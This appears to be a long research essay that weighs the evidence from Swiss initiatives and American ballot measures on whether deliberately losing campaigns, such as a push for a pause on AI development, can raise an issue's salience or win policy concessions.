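# Can deliberately losing campaigns shift the agenda on AI risk?

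## Losing campaigns, their aims and how to measure their effects

In a deliberately losing campaign, sponsors try to pass a law they expect to be defeated, for the sake of the campaign's other effects. They may want newspapers to cover a neglected issue, or a government to offer half of what they ask. The best-known cases come from Switzerland, where campaigners forced votes on abolishing the army in 1989 and on an unconditional basic income in 2016, and lost both, as they had expected. American campaigners reason similarly. Jacob's *Tax Attack* gives the view of Dane Waters of the Initiative and Referendum Institute as "Even if you lose, it tells you something."

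Some people who worry about advanced AI have adopted the idea. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the failure of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and argues that campaigners should push for a pause in AI development even if a different policy wins in the end. The hope is to widen the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can discuss without looking extreme. Whether this works matters for proposals such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is unlikely to pass. Most of the evidence comes from other fields, and much of it concerns campaigns that were trying to win.

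### How a proposal reaches a vote

An initiative is a proposed law or constitutional change that citizens put to a public vote by collecting signatures. Linder and Mueller (2021) describe the Swiss version in *Swiss Democracy*. Sponsors need 100,000 signatures within 18 months, and at the national level they can only propose changes to the constitution. The government and parliament must then take a position, and may draft a milder counter-proposal on the same subject. To pass, an initiative needs a majority of voters both nationwide and in most of the cantons, the country's member states. About one in ten passes.

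The United States has no national initiative, but New America's *A Case for Responsibly Expanding Citizen-Led Policymaking in the United States* counts 26 states with some form of it. Twenty-one states let citizens propose ordinary laws, according to Ballotpedia's *What states allow citizens to initiate ballot measures* (2024). Some send the proposal straight to the voters, while others give the legislature a chance to adopt it first. Qualifying for the ballot can be difficult. California requires 546,651 signatures for a law and 874,641 for a constitutional amendment, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide*. Sponsors have 180 days to collect them, according to Ballotpedia's *Signature requirements for ballot measures in California*.

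The broader term "referendum" covers any public vote on a policy question, whoever put the question on the ballot. Swiss writers often use it only for votes on something parliament has already decided. Americans call a citizen challenge to an enacted law a "veto referendum."

A messaging bill is one that a legislator introduces, or forces a vote on, to state a position, with no realistic chance that it becomes law. This takes much less effort than an initiative, since it needs one willing legislator instead of half a million signatures. But most bills in the US Congress die in committee without a vote, whereas a Swiss initiative with enough valid signatures obliges the government, parliament and finally the voters to deal with it. Caroni and Vatter (2016), in *Vom Ventil zum Wahlkampfinstrument*, attribute the initiative's power to raise new subjects to these procedural rules. So evidence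 that Swiss initiatives attract attention does not automatically apply to messaging bills.

### Expecting defeat, hoping to win, and withdrawing

Campaigns that end without a new law look alike in a list of results, but their sponsors may have wanted quite different things.

Some sponsors of losing campaigns never expected to win. Linder and Mueller describe radical groups that draft "long-shot" proposals because they want to discuss a taboo and refuse to compromise. Other sponsors hope to win and fall short. They have strong reason to soften their text because, as Linder and Mueller note, an initiative seeking direct success must usually be modest. A study of campaigns that hoped to win therefore covers mostly milder proposals, probably with more money behind them and more serious opponents, so its findings deserve less weight when applied to long shots.

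A third group withdraws before the vote. Since 2014, California has let sponsors withdraw an initiative after officials verify its signatures, until 131 days before the election. Ballotpedia's *List of California ballot initiatives that were withdrawn after signature verification* records 14 withdrawn measures by December 2024, a few of them veto referendums. In ten cases the legislature had passed a compromise bill, and in an eleventh it put a compromise amendment on the ballot. Those sponsors did not lose in any ordinary sense, and a tally of defeated measures would miss them.

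In practice, sponsors mix these aims. In 2016 the Effective Altruism Foundation launched an initiative in Zurich to devote 1 percent of the city's budget to highly effective global health charities. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, reports that the organizers thought the publicity would justify the effort whatever the result. They had asked for $87 million, but withdrew the initiative in favor of a counter-proposal to raise the city's aid budget from about $2.5 million a year to about $8 million. Voters approved the counter-proposal in 2019 with 70 percent of the vote.

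*Social Choice, Crypto-Initiatives, and Policymaking by Direct Democracy* (Kousser and McCubbins, 2005) uses the term "crypto-initiative" for a measure whose sponsors mainly want something other than the policy, such as higher turnout for their party. Such sponsors do not necessarily expect to lose. When the community group ACORN backed a higher minimum wage in Florida in 2004, its listed goals were to increase Democratic turnout, pass the initiative and build lasting political capacity.

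Kousser and McCubbins also offer a simple model of when a group that does care about policy will go to the ballot. Let SQ be the current policy, i the sponsor's proposal and F the policy the legislature would adopt if somebody lobbied it to act. The initiative passes with probability p and costs C_I, while lobbying costs C_L. Distance from the current policy stands for the sponsor's gain. The sponsor prefers an initiative to lobbying when

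p × |SQ − i| − C_I > |SQ − F| − C_L

and prefers it to doing nothing when the left side is above zero. If initiatives cost more than lobbying, a proposal close to F is not worth taking to the ballot, so the ballot collects the more extreme ones.

When p is close to zero, the left side is close to −C_I, a pure loss, so nobody who cared only about passing this law now would run the campaign. A deliberately losing campaign makes sense only if it brings some further benefit, B, that exceeds the cost of the campaign, and if B − C_I is also more than the same group could have got by lobbying. Kousser and McCubbins do not include B, but the dispute over deliberately losing campaigns is about how large it is and whether it might be negative.

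### What an initiative can do besides pass

Swiss political scientists have already listed candidates for B. Caroni and Vatter take their list from Wolf Linder, who distinguishes four basic functions of the initiative and divides one of them in two. They sorted 137 initiatives, launched between October 1987 and October 2015, by main function.

| Function | How it works | How Caroni and Vatter recognized it | Initiatives |
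|---|---|---|---|
| Direct change of law | Voters accept the proposal, usually against the authorities' advice | Voters accepted it | 12 |
| Bargaining chip | The authorities make a partial concession to head it off | It drew a successful counter-proposal | 40 |
| Later stimulus to legislation | Voters reject it, and legislators later adopt part of it | Expert judgment | 5 |
| Catalyst of debate | A demand too new or radical for law gets people talking | Expert judgment | 40 |
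| Mobilization of supporters | The campaign rallies the sponsor's members and voters | A party ran it in the year before a national election, or experts judged it so | 19 |
| None of these | | | 21 |

Caroni and Vatter asked whether parties had turned the initiative from a way of making law into a campaign tool, as Swiss critics often complain. They found no clear trend over three decades.

The catalyst row is the most relevant to deliberately losing campaigns, but it has the weakest evidence. Two experts on Swiss politics, one of them Vatter, chose its initiatives from those not already placed in another category. They looked for novel and extreme demands that were ahead of their time. Nobody measured whether coverage or concern rose, so the 40 catalysts are initiatives that the experts thought had shaped debate, rather than demonstrated effects. Some of the most recent ones may be in the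 wrong row, because the authorities had not yet had time to respond with a counter-proposal.

The figure of five for later stimulus, by contrast, is probably too low. Caroni and Vatter point out that it is often difficult to trace a new law back to an old initiative because so many things influence legislation. They mostly counted concessions made before the vote and left long-term effects to case-by-case judgment.

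They also admit that the list doesn't clearly separate what sponsors intend from what they achieve. A committee can announce that it wants a bargain and not get one. The initiative "against mass immigration", which they treat as a mobilization exercise, unexpectedly passed. A sponsor who plans to lose should consider that the campaign might win.

It is uncertain how well the list applies elsewhere. In their chapter *Comparative Perspectives*, Linder and Mueller write that they know of no American equivalent to Swiss bargaining under the threat of a referendum, perhaps because US interest groups can attach their wishes to unrelated bills. California's withdrawals suggest that this claim is too strong, at least for a state with a formal deadline for striking a deal. One of them was a veto referendum on fast-food wages, which its sponsors withdrew in 2023 after a compromise bill.

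### Public, media and policy agendas

An agenda is the set of issues getting serious attention. Caroni and Vatter's definition of the catalyst function covers attention in politics, the media and the public together, but it helps to consider each separately because a campaign can change one without changing the others.

Pollsters measure the public agenda by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. Search-engine data are a rougher substitute. For the media agenda, researchers count stories on a subject, preferably as a share of all stories, since the total volume of news also changes. For the policy agenda, they track what officials spend time on, including bills, hearings, parliamentary questions and eventually laws and budgets.

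Swiss parliaments have to debate every valid initiative, so a rise in parliamentary attention before the vote is partly a result of the procedure. Better signs that a campaign has shifted the agenda are coverage that continues after the vote, or bills from politicians who had no part in the campaign.

Attention to an issue, or salience, also differs from support for a particular position on it. In June 2026 Swiss voters rejected an initiative to keep the country's population below ten million. *VOX-Analyse Juni 2026* (gfs.bern, 2026), a survey of 3,305 voters, found that they acknowledged the strain described by the initiative but thought the remedy went too far and carried economic risks. Three months earlier, according to *VOX-Analyse März 2026* (gfs.bern, 2026), voters broadly agreed with the basic concern behind an initiative on cash, but the more moderate counter-proposal won. A poll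 showing that people worry about AI would likewise reveal little about whether they support a ban.

### Losing compared with what?

After a campaign loses, support for its cause may rise, or a legislature may pass a similar law five years later. To attribute either change to the campaign, researchers have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. They can compare losing with winning, which shows how much sponsors lost by being defeated at the ballot box, or with not campaigning at all, the no-campaign baseline. Only the second comparison helps a group that expects to lose decide whether to campaign, because winning is not a realistic option for it.

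What would have happened without a campaign is hard to observe, and guesses about it err in a predictable direction. In an invented example, twenty towns have no rules on leaf blowers. In ten of them, 35 percent of residents want a ban, and that share grows by 3 points a year as the towns get denser. In the other ten, support stays at 30 percent. Town councils adopt a ban once support passes 50 percent.

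Campaigners go where they sense that support is growing, so they force votes in eight of the growing towns and two of the static ones. They lose every vote, and in this example their campaigns change nobody's mind. Six years later, support in the growing towns has reached 53 percent and all ten of them have a ban, while none of the static towns has one.

| | Towns with a losing campaign | Towns without one |
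|---|---|---|
| Support growing | 8 of 8 adopt a ban | 2 of 2 adopt a ban |
| Support static | 0 of 2 | 0 of 8 |
| All towns | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Growing support produced both the campaigns and the bans, which makes the bottom row misleading. In that row, a ban is four times as likely where a campaign had failed, but the rows above it show no effect from losing. A hidden common cause like growing support is called a confounder, and the campaigners' habit of picking promising towns is called selection. Comparing one town before and after its vote would also mislead, because support rose 18 points without any help from the vote.

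The measures that reach the ballot are also a selected sample. Rethink Priorities cites the economist John Matsusaka's warning that looking only at the propositions voters see misses part of the initiative process's effect, because legislators sometimes change policy to avoid a vote.

Even well-placed observers misjudge these effects. In 2004 Ohio voted on banning same-sex marriage, and Republicans hoped the measure would bring out conservatives to vote for George W. Bush. Bush carried the state, and local analysts credited the measure with raising turnout in Republican areas. Kousser and McCubbins report that the political scientist Daniel Smith analyzed the county figures and found no significant effect on turnout, although support for the measure did affect the vote for Bush.

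A popular remedy for confounding is regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold. A ballot measure that got 50.2 percent and one that got 49.8 percent probably had similar support, trends and opponents, and something as trivial as the weather may be why only one passed. Researchers plot an outcome, such as public support five years later, against the vote share, fit a line on each side of 50 percent and measure the jump at the threshold. If nobody can control which side of the threshold a close result falls on, that jump estimates the effect of passing rather than failing.

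Comparing measures that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed works well for studying losing versus winning, but it can't show how losing differs from not campaigning, because both groups went through a full campaign. If campaigning added 5 points to later support whatever the result, it would add them on both sides of the 50 percent threshold, and the jump in later support at the threshold would be zero. The jump could also be zero if campaigning did nothing. The method is also hard to apply to long shots because they finish far from 50 percent, and the average Swiss initiative gets only about 30 percent.

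To estimate what would have happened without a campaign, a researcher needs places or periods that had no campaign but were otherwise on the same path. In the leaf-blower case, old opinion polls would make this possible by letting a researcher compare towns with and without campaigns where support was growing at the outset. A threshold earlier in the process could also help, if a researcher compared petitions that barely qualified for the ballot with petitions that barely missed. Both groups would have spent months gathering signatures, however, so this comparison would measure the effect of the vote and the run-up to it, but not that of the petition drive.

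## Media attention and public knowledge

The simplest argument for a campaign whose organizers expect to lose is that people will hear about the issue. For that to happen, the campaign has to qualify for the ballot, officials have to respond, journalists have to cover the response and the argument around it, and voters have to notice the coverage. Some of that attention also has to last if the campaign is to matter after polling day. Researchers have a fair amount of evidence on what voters notice before a vote, but much less on how long their attention lasts.

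### From signatures to news coverage

Swiss officials have to respond to every qualified initiative. Caroni and Vatter argue that this secures media attention, and that qualifying can itself persuade the government or the public that an issue is important. American officials have to put a qualified initiative on the ballot, but politicians can mostly ignore it, except in states that send it to the legislature first.

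A campaign that is guaranteed a hearing may still get little coverage, because it competes with other campaigns for space in the same newspapers. Swiss campaigners launched 70 initiatives between 2010 and 2014, compared with 31 to 46 in each earlier five-year period since 1985.

In 2004, 13 American states voted on banning same-sex marriage, and these votes give some idea of how a ballot measure affects coverage. Donovan, Tolbert and Smith (2008), in *Priming Presidential Votes by Direct Democracy*, compared newspapers in states with a measure on the November ballot with similar newspapers elsewhere. They tracked how each newspaper's stories on gay marriage were spread from January to October. Coverage in both groups peaked around early March, when officials in San Francisco and Portland were marrying same-sex couples, and was low by early August. It peaked again in October in most of the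 newspapers from states with a measure. Elsewhere, 14 of 16 newspapers gave the subject less attention in late October than in February.

So the measures seem to have revived coverage that had faded. But these figures show only when each newspaper covered the subject, not how much. A newspaper with ten stories in the year could have the same curve as one with a thousand.

The measures also had help that a long-shot campaign might not get. President Bush had endorsed a constitutional ban in February, and his campaign officials in states with measures worked to link his opponent, John Kerry, to same-sex marriage. But Donovan and colleagues note that many of the state marriage campaigns had small budgets, which is mildly encouraging for sponsors without much money.

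### Who notices a measure

Some ballot measures become far better known than others. Nicholson (2003), in *The Political Environment and Ballot Proposition Awareness*, studied why, using data on California elections between 1956 and 2000. Media coverage, campaign spending, the number of days left before the election, voter fatigue, the electoral cycle, and whether the subject touched on morality, civil liberties or civil rights all helped explain how many voters had heard of a proposition. A sponsor with neither money nor coverage therefore can't count on the ballot alone to make a proposal known.

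Public awareness of ballot measures can rise quickly in the last weeks of a campaign, even when the measures go on to fail. In 2005 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger called a special election in California, and voters rejected all eight measures on the ballot. Before the vote, the Public Policy Institute of California found that 81 percent of likely voters were following news of the election at least somewhat closely, up from 69 percent in September. A majority could name a measure when asked which one interested them most. But these measures had a famous governor and expensive campaigns behind them, and their sponsors wanted to win.

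Rising awareness of a ballot measure doesn't necessarily help its sponsor, either. California Healthline's *Support for Proposition 54 Declining as Awareness Increases, Poll Finds* reports that a 2003 measure to stop California's government from collecting most racial data lost support as more people heard of it.

Polls on awareness also need careful reading, because people claim to know about measures they can't name. The University of Arkansas' *Study Finds Majority of Public Is Unfamiliar With Ballot Measures* describes how three political scientists tried to avoid this problem. Earlier pollsters typically asked whether people had heard of a particular measure, and 64 to 75 percent said yes. The researchers instead asked more than 800 Arkansans whether they knew of any measures on the coming ballot, then asked those who said yes which ones interested them.

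In 2014, 46 percent of the sample claimed to know of a measure, but only 30 percent of the sample could name one of the five on the ballot. In 2016 the figures were 49 and 23 percent, so more than half of those who claimed to know of a measure couldn't name one. Fewer than 1 percent knew all of the measures in either year. People with more education and more interest in politics were more likely both to name a measure and to claim knowledge they didn't have.

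The marriage measures were better known. In the October 2004 survey that Donovan and colleagues used, 45 percent of respondents in states with these measures mentioned gay marriage when asked, without prompting, what was on their ballot. That is probably close to the most awareness a ballot measure can get, because gay marriage had been national news for most of the year.

### What voters learn

Voters can know that a measure exists without knowing anything about the problem behind it. They might remember that something about AI is on the ballot but have no idea why anyone thinks AI is dangerous.

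Political scientists have mostly studied a third outcome, general knowledge of politics. *The Instrumental and Educative Effects of Ballot Measures* (Smith and Tolbert 2007) separates the "instrumental" effects of ballot measures on policy from their "educative" effects on voters. Reformers a century ago hoped that citizens who made laws would become better informed and more active. Early research gave this hope some support. *Enhancing Civic Engagement* (Tolbert, McNeal and Smith 2003) used national election surveys from 1996, 1998 and 2000 and found that exposure to initiatives made people more likely to vote.

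The claim about knowledge has held up badly. Seabrook, Dyck and Lascher (2015), in *The ballot initiative process does not make people more generally knowledgeable*, combined surveys from 2004, 2006 and 2008 that covered more than 120,000 voters in 48 states. They measured exposure to initiatives in four ways:

- whether the state had an initiative process at all
- how many initiatives it averaged per year
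- how many were on the ballot in that election
- how much money per resident the two sides spent

None of these had a significant positive effect on political knowledge, whether judged by factual questions about government or by the interviewer's impression of the respondent. Voters in Oregon and California, who often decide on initiatives, gained no more knowledge than voters in states that rarely use them.

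Seabrook and colleagues matched voters in states with and without initiatives on their characteristics, in case differences between the voters were hiding a real effect. In the journal version, *Do Ballot Initiatives Increase General Political Knowledge?*, they again report no relationship between initiatives and political knowledge after controlling for a wide range of variables. Dyck and Lascher reach a similar view of the wider literature in *Initiatives without Engagement*. They conclude that the initiative process didn't make people trust government more or feel that they could influence it, though it raised turnout in some circumstances and drew more interest groups into politics.

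This weakens the idea that initiatives make better citizens, but it does less damage to the case for deliberately losing campaigns. A group worried about a neglected risk needs voters to know more about that risk, not about government in general, and Seabrook and colleagues allow that a measure may teach people about its own subject. To test this, researchers would have to ask factual questions about that subject before and after a campaign, in places with and without the measure. Survey questions about the structure of government would miss the effect even if it were large.

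### How much weight voters give the issue

A ballot measure could also change politics without teaching voters much, by making them think of an issue when they choose candidates. Political scientists call this priming. The 2004 state votes on same-sex marriage provide a good test, because only some states held them and pollsters had asked the same questions before the autumn campaign.

In August and again in October, the Pew Research Center asked people how important each of 16 issues would be to their choice of president. Donovan and colleagues compared the answers in the 13 states that had marriage measures with those in the rest. In August, the share who called gay marriage very important did not differ significantly between the two groups. Because the groups started from a similar position, they allow the comparison between places with and without a vote that was missing for the leaf-blower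 towns.

By October a gap had opened between states with measures and those without. After adjusting for party, religion, education and other characteristics, the odds that someone called the issue very important were about 28 percent higher in the states with measures. That would raise a share of 30 percent to roughly 35 percent. The evidence for this overall gap is weak, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.074). There is clearer evidence that the gap depended on how much thought people had given to the presidential election.

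| Thought given to the election | States with a marriage measure | Other states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite a lot | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Some | 32% | 23% | 9 points |
| Only a little | 41% | 19% | 22 points |
| None | 50% | 16% | 34 points |

*Estimated chance of calling gay marriage very important to one's presidential vote, October 2004.*

About 70 percent of respondents were in the top row, where the measures made almost no difference. The bottom rows show large differences, but few people were in them, and the model assumes that the effect grows steadily as interest falls. People in those rows are also the least likely to vote or write to a politician. Donovan and colleagues had expected the effect to be smaller among people who follow politics closely, because they already have the issue in mind.

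They also found an effect on candidate choice. For an otherwise typical independent who called gay marriage very important, the estimated chance of supporting Bush was 69 percent in states with a marriage measure and 53 percent elsewhere. There was no comparable difference between the two groups of states for terrorism, Iraq, the economy or "moral values", which makes it less likely that voters in the states with a measure were simply unusual.

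Nicholson (2005), in *Voting the Agenda*, reports similar effects for ballot measures on abortion, taxes, illegal immigration and other subjects. The measures influenced how people voted for candidates, even when the candidates weren't campaigning on the issue or were running for an office unrelated to it. The closest of these cases to AI risk is probably the proposed nuclear weapons freeze, which was on the ballot in several states in 1982, because it was a coordinated national campaign about a dangerous technology.

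All 13 marriage measures passed, with 70 percent of the vote on average. Pew did the October survey before election day, so winning in November can't explain the result in most of these states, but the measures' popularity might. Candidates have good reason to talk about a proposal that most voters like, and less reason to attach themselves to one that will lose by forty points. A long-shot campaign may therefore have to generate its own coverage. The survey answers also partly reflect which side people were on, since in August 81 percent of those who called gay marriage very important also opposed it.

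### After the vote

Attention to most issues fades. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described a pattern in which experts worry about a problem for years, the public discovers it with alarm, and interest then gradually declines. Coverage of gay marriage followed this pattern between March and August 2004. Donovan and colleagues suggest that a ballot campaign can extend the cycle or change its timing, so that attention peaks while people are choosing candidates. Even short-lived attention could then affect who gets elected.

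Their newspaper data stop at the end of October, so they can't show what happened to coverage after the vote. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff found that an issue becomes less salient after a referendum on it, as one would expect once the advertising stops and journalists have no result to wait for.

How quickly public concern fades matters a great deal to a campaign that expects to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign raises the share of people who call an issue very important by 5 points, and that half of the remaining gain disappears every three months. After a year, only 0.3 points are left, which a typical poll of a thousand people, with a margin of error of about 3 points, couldn't detect. If the gain halved every two years instead, about 3.5 points would remain after a year.

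One poll offers weak evidence that awareness can survive a defeat. In 2008 Californians voted on Proposition 4, which would have required doctors to notify a parent before a minor's abortion. Voters had rejected similar measures in 2005 and 2006. According to California Healthline's *New Field Poll Finds Voters Unaware of Initiatives on Nov. Ballot*, 45 percent of voters had heard of Proposition 4 by July, almost double the figure for the next best-known of the five measures in the poll. The earlier votes might be the reason, as the San Francisco Chronicle suggested, but abortion is also the kind of moral issue that Nicholson found voters notice anyway. People may also have said they had heard of a measure they couldn't have named, as many Arkansans did.

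### The vote to abolish the Swiss army

On November 26, 1989, Swiss voters voted on an initiative by a pacifist organization, the Group for a Switzerland without an Army, to abolish the country's army. Caroni and Vatter write that the demand was so radical that from the start the group couldn't count on winning, but that it set off a fundamental debate about what the army was for.

The initiative lost by 64 percent to 36. In swissinfo.ch's *Every three months, a revolution*, the journalist Lukas Leuzinger writes that military and political leaders still saw the result as a heavy defeat, because over a third of voters wanted no army. He writes that the army had been a "sacred cow" throughout the Cold War but received much less deference afterwards. When the same group launched an initiative in the mid-1990s to ban arms exports, the government and parliament quickly tightened the law on arms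 sales. That initiative lost too, with just over 20 percent in favor.

If Leuzinger is right, the size of the yes vote mattered as well as the publicity, because politicians learned something new about the public from it. That makes the strategy riskier than it looks, because if the yes vote had been 5 percent, politicians would have learned that the army was safe.

The Berlin Wall opened 17 days before the Swiss vote on abolishing the army, which makes it hard to tell how much the campaign changed. In the following years Switzerland cut its army by about a third and created a civilian alternative to military service. The end of the Soviet threat would probably have led to a smaller army even without the campaign. Belgium, the Netherlands and France also shrank their forces in the 1990s, without any vote on abolishing them, and all three decided to end conscription, which Switzerland kept.

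There is a somewhat better case that the campaign led to the civilian service. Swiss voters rejected a proposal for one in 1984 and accepted another by a huge margin in 1992. The end of the Cold War and the army vote both came between those dates, so the timing alone can't separate their effects. The fall of the Berlin Wall may even have raised the yes vote in the army referendum.

The tighter rules on arms exports are easier to connect to campaigning, since Leuzinger describes them as an attempt to undercut the later initiative. It isn't clear how much the 1989 result contributed to them. The great debate about the army surely happened, though Caroni and Vatter don't measure it. It is much harder to say how much of that debate would have happened anyway, with the Warsaw Pact collapsing.

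### The vote on a basic income

The initiative for an unconditional basic income is a clearer case of a campaign that didn't need to win. Caroni and Vatter say its sponsors intended it from the start to stimulate debate. Under the proposal, the state would have paid everyone enough to live on, whether or not they worked. The proposed constitutional text left the amount to parliament, though the campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults. On June 5, 2016, about 23 percent of voters supported the initiative.

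Caroni and Vatter published their article the same year, too early to judge any lasting effects. The later record is mixed. Switzerland didn't adopt a basic income, and a second national initiative, launched in 2021, failed to collect enough signatures. Collecting them should have been easy if the first campaign had left behind a large and motivated public. But in 2022, about 46 percent of voters in the city of Zurich supported a much more modest proposal, a scientific trial of basic income. Zurich is more left-wing than the country as a whole, so comparing this result with the national vote doesn't show that support doubled.

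The Swiss vote also came during a wave of interest in basic income elsewhere. In 2015, a year before the vote, Finland's government promised a trial, and in January 2017 it started paying 2,000 unemployed people. Measuring the effect of the Swiss campaign would require comparing Swiss coverage of basic income with coverage in countries such as Austria and Germany, and following both for several years after the vote.

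## How support changes during a campaign and after a defeat

A campaign can attract attention and still finish with less support than it seemed to have at the start. Ballot measures for popular policies often do much worse in the vote than in the polls. Even a group that expects to lose should care about this, because politicians and voters will draw conclusions from how badly it loses.

Jonathan Robinson of the data firm Catalist and the political scientists Christopher Warshaw and John Sides matched about 200 American ballot measures with survey estimates of support for similar policies in the same states. Robinson described the results to Grossmann (2022), in *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*. The correlation between the estimates and the votes was between 0.6 and 0.7, so polls are a fair guide to which measures will do better than others. But the gap between estimate and vote,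 small where opinion was evenly split, was largest for the most popular proposals, whichever side had put them forward, which makes polls a poor guide to how many votes such proposals will get. Background checks for gun buyers and parental consent for abortion both fell well short of their polls. Catalist's *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (2021) describes the same pattern by state, with liberal measures underperforming in Democratic states and conservative ones in Republican states.

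About 90 percent of the proposals had majority support in the surveys, since sponsors usually choose something they think will pass. Researchers therefore know much less about what happens to a proposal that starts with 30 percent support.

### Background checks in Maine and Nevada

In November 2016, Maine and Nevada voted on similar measures to require background checks for gun sales between private individuals. Everytown for Gun Safety, a group founded by the billionaire Michael Bloomberg, backed both. Support for such checks was often above 80 percent in national polls.

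| | Maine | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated support for the idea in the state | | 86% |
| September poll on the measure | 61% for, 33% against, 6% undecided | 58% for, 32% against, 10% unsure |
| October poll on the measure | | 54% for, 38% against, 8% unsure |
| Yes vote in November | 48.2% | 50.4% |

The Maine poll, which Central Maine reported, covered 509 people. Even if every undecided respondent had voted no, the measure would have won 61% to 39%. But the Maine Secretary of State (2016) counted 366,770 votes for it and 394,157 against. Unless the poll was very inaccurate or many supporters didn't vote, about a fifth of the people who backed the measure in September had changed their minds by November.

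Support in Nevada fell in two stages. The 86 percent is Warshaw's estimate, based on a survey question about background checks for all gun sales. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevada Poll* asked about the measure itself in late September, and 64 percent of those with an opinion were in favor. That share was 59 percent in the October poll reported in Pahrump Valley Times' *Poll*. Support was therefore already about 22 points below Warshaw's estimate six weeks before election day, and the final vote was 36 points below it. The surveys used different methods, so this split is approximate, but it suggests that the late advertising caused less than half of the gap.

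### From a popular idea to a legal text

The wording probably caused part of the early loss. Surveys usually ask whether people support background checks on all gun sales. Nevada's ballot asked whether voters wanted to amend Chapter 202 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, then set out the prohibition and its exceptions in one long legal sentence.

In *Polls vs. initiative results*, Mellman, the pollster for the Nevada campaign, says his firm tested several drafts of ballot language for the same measure and found that support varied by 25 points. He also cites Washington state, where voters rejected mandatory labels on genetically modified food. Polls had found 89 to 95 percent in favor of labels, but 45 to 66 percent when the wording was closer to the ballot's. Mellman concludes that votes on ballot measures are often a poor measure of public opinion. As a pollster, he would be inclined to think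 so, but the effect of wording is large enough to take seriously. Anyone hoping to turn a favorable poll on AI regulation into votes should expect a similar drop.

### Unsure voters and the existing law

Status quo bias is the tendency of unsure voters to prefer the existing law. *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* (Robinson, Warshaw and Sides, 2023) reports two rounds of survey experiments on how much of the gap between issue polls and ballot results this bias explains. In 2020, about 3,000 people answered questions on government-run health care and paid family leave. Some were asked about the policy alone, and others about changing from the current system to the new one. In 2022, about 6,000 people answered questions on Medicaid expansion, parental consent for abortion, background checks and marijuana legalization. These questions came in three versions: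 a standard one, one that stressed the change, and one in ballot language.

Robinson told Grossmann that stressing the change a measure would make generally lowered support, mostly among people who were unsure or only weakly in favor. Ballot language sometimes lowered it just as much. But Robinson and colleagues conclude that status quo bias probably explains only some of the gap between polls and votes, and the effect didn't always go in the direction they predicted.

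Voters may also be wrong about existing law. Bangor Daily News' *Maine rejects expanded gun background checks in rebuke to Bloomberg* (2016) cites a Yale study in which more than two-fifths of Americans thought universal background checks were already law. A Maine sheriff encouraged this belief in a television advertisement against the measure. Someone who supports background checks and thinks they already exist has no reason to vote for them.

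### Cues from parties and politicians

Voters who don't want to study a measure can follow the recommendation of a politician or party they trust, which political scientists call a cue. Nevada's governor, its attorney general and 16 of its 17 county sheriffs opposed the background-check measure, according to the Nevada Appeal's *Voters approve marijuana, gun background checks*. Mellman had warned his clients that more than half of the electorate were gun owners, Republicans or both, and that the campaign would be in trouble if the vote became a matter of identity. In the September poll, 73 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans supported the measure.

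The effect of cues is hard to measure because politicians tend to share their voters' views. Kläy, Eichenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Makers as Decision-Shapers*, tried to get around this with a regression discontinuity based on Swiss parliamentary elections. In each canton, they identified the candidate who narrowly won a seat and the one who narrowly missed, and kept the cases where the two disagreed about a proposal that later went to a national vote. They then compared cantons where the proposal's supporter narrowly won with cantons where its opponent did. They assumed that candidates who never sat in parliament held their party's position.

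The data cover 1,366 usable pairs of candidates across 263 national votes, including initiatives, between 1996 and 2026. Electing the supporter instead of the opponent raised the canton's yes vote by 8.7 percentage points, from an average of about 47 percent. Turnout didn't change, so voters apparently changed their minds. The effect was largest on proposals that voters found hard to understand, and close to zero on simpler ones.

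An effect of nearly nine points from one legislator seems too large, particularly in cantons with many legislators, such as Zurich, which has 36 seats in the lower house. The estimate also depends on how close an election must be for Kläy and colleagues to count it. It rises to about 21 points if they use only the very closest races and falls to 5.6 if they double the usual range. They expected legislators to matter more on votes that people considered unimportant, because voters would know less about those issues, but found the reverse. The study is good evidence that cues from politicians affect votes, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is.

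A proposal far outside the mainstream usually has few supporters among politicians, so most of the cues voters receive will be against it.

*The Dynamics of Public Opinion in Direct Democracy Campaigns* (Petitpas and Sciarini, British Journal of Political Science, 2025) tracks how voters learn these cues during a campaign. It uses a survey that questioned a fresh sample on each of the last 40 days before the vote, with 1,624 interviews about two California initiatives on sports betting and 2,408 about two Swiss votes, one on climate policy and one on corporate tax. The survey asked respondents to name their own party's recommendation and react to six arguments about each measure.

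The share of partisans who knew their party's recommendation rose in all four campaigns, but to very different levels. By the end, about 80 percent of Swiss partisans knew their party's position on the climate law, and just over half knew it on the tax. In California, most partisans still got their party's position wrong the day before the election, after the two sides had spent $400 million. Respondents had less trouble with the arguments. By the last days, they answered "don't know" to fewer than one of the six arguments on average, and their votes increasingly matched their opinions of them.

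One of the betting initiatives, Proposition 26, was an exception. The Democratic Party took no position on it, and Petitpas and Sciarini classed about 62 percent of respondents' votes as inconsistent with the respondents' views on the arguments. That figure is somewhat inflated because it includes people with mixed views and people who hadn't decided. If the parties ignore a long-shot measure, many people could likewise vote no even though they agree with much of what its sponsors say.

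Learning more also didn't persuade most voters to support the initiatives. Sixty-seven percent voted against Proposition 26, and 82 percent voted against the other betting initiative. A campaign can teach voters about its subject and, in doing so, help them decide they oppose the proposal.

### Opposition arguments

Campaign professionals have long believed that "no" has an advantage in ballot campaigns. This could be because unsure voters default to no without hearing any arguments, or because people give objections more weight than arguments in favor. *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2018) favors the second explanation. In two survey experiments, people saw arguments for or against ballot measures and then said how they would vote. Arguments against a measure produced more no votes, but arguments for it didn't produce more yes votes.

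Robinson's experiments suggest that the first explanation is also partly right, since support fell when only the wording of the question changed. The two explanations have different consequences for a group that expects to lose. If voters default to no, a strange new proposal will do badly even when nobody campaigns against it. If opposition arguments cause most of the drop in support, a proposal that opponents consider too hopeless to fight might do surprisingly well.

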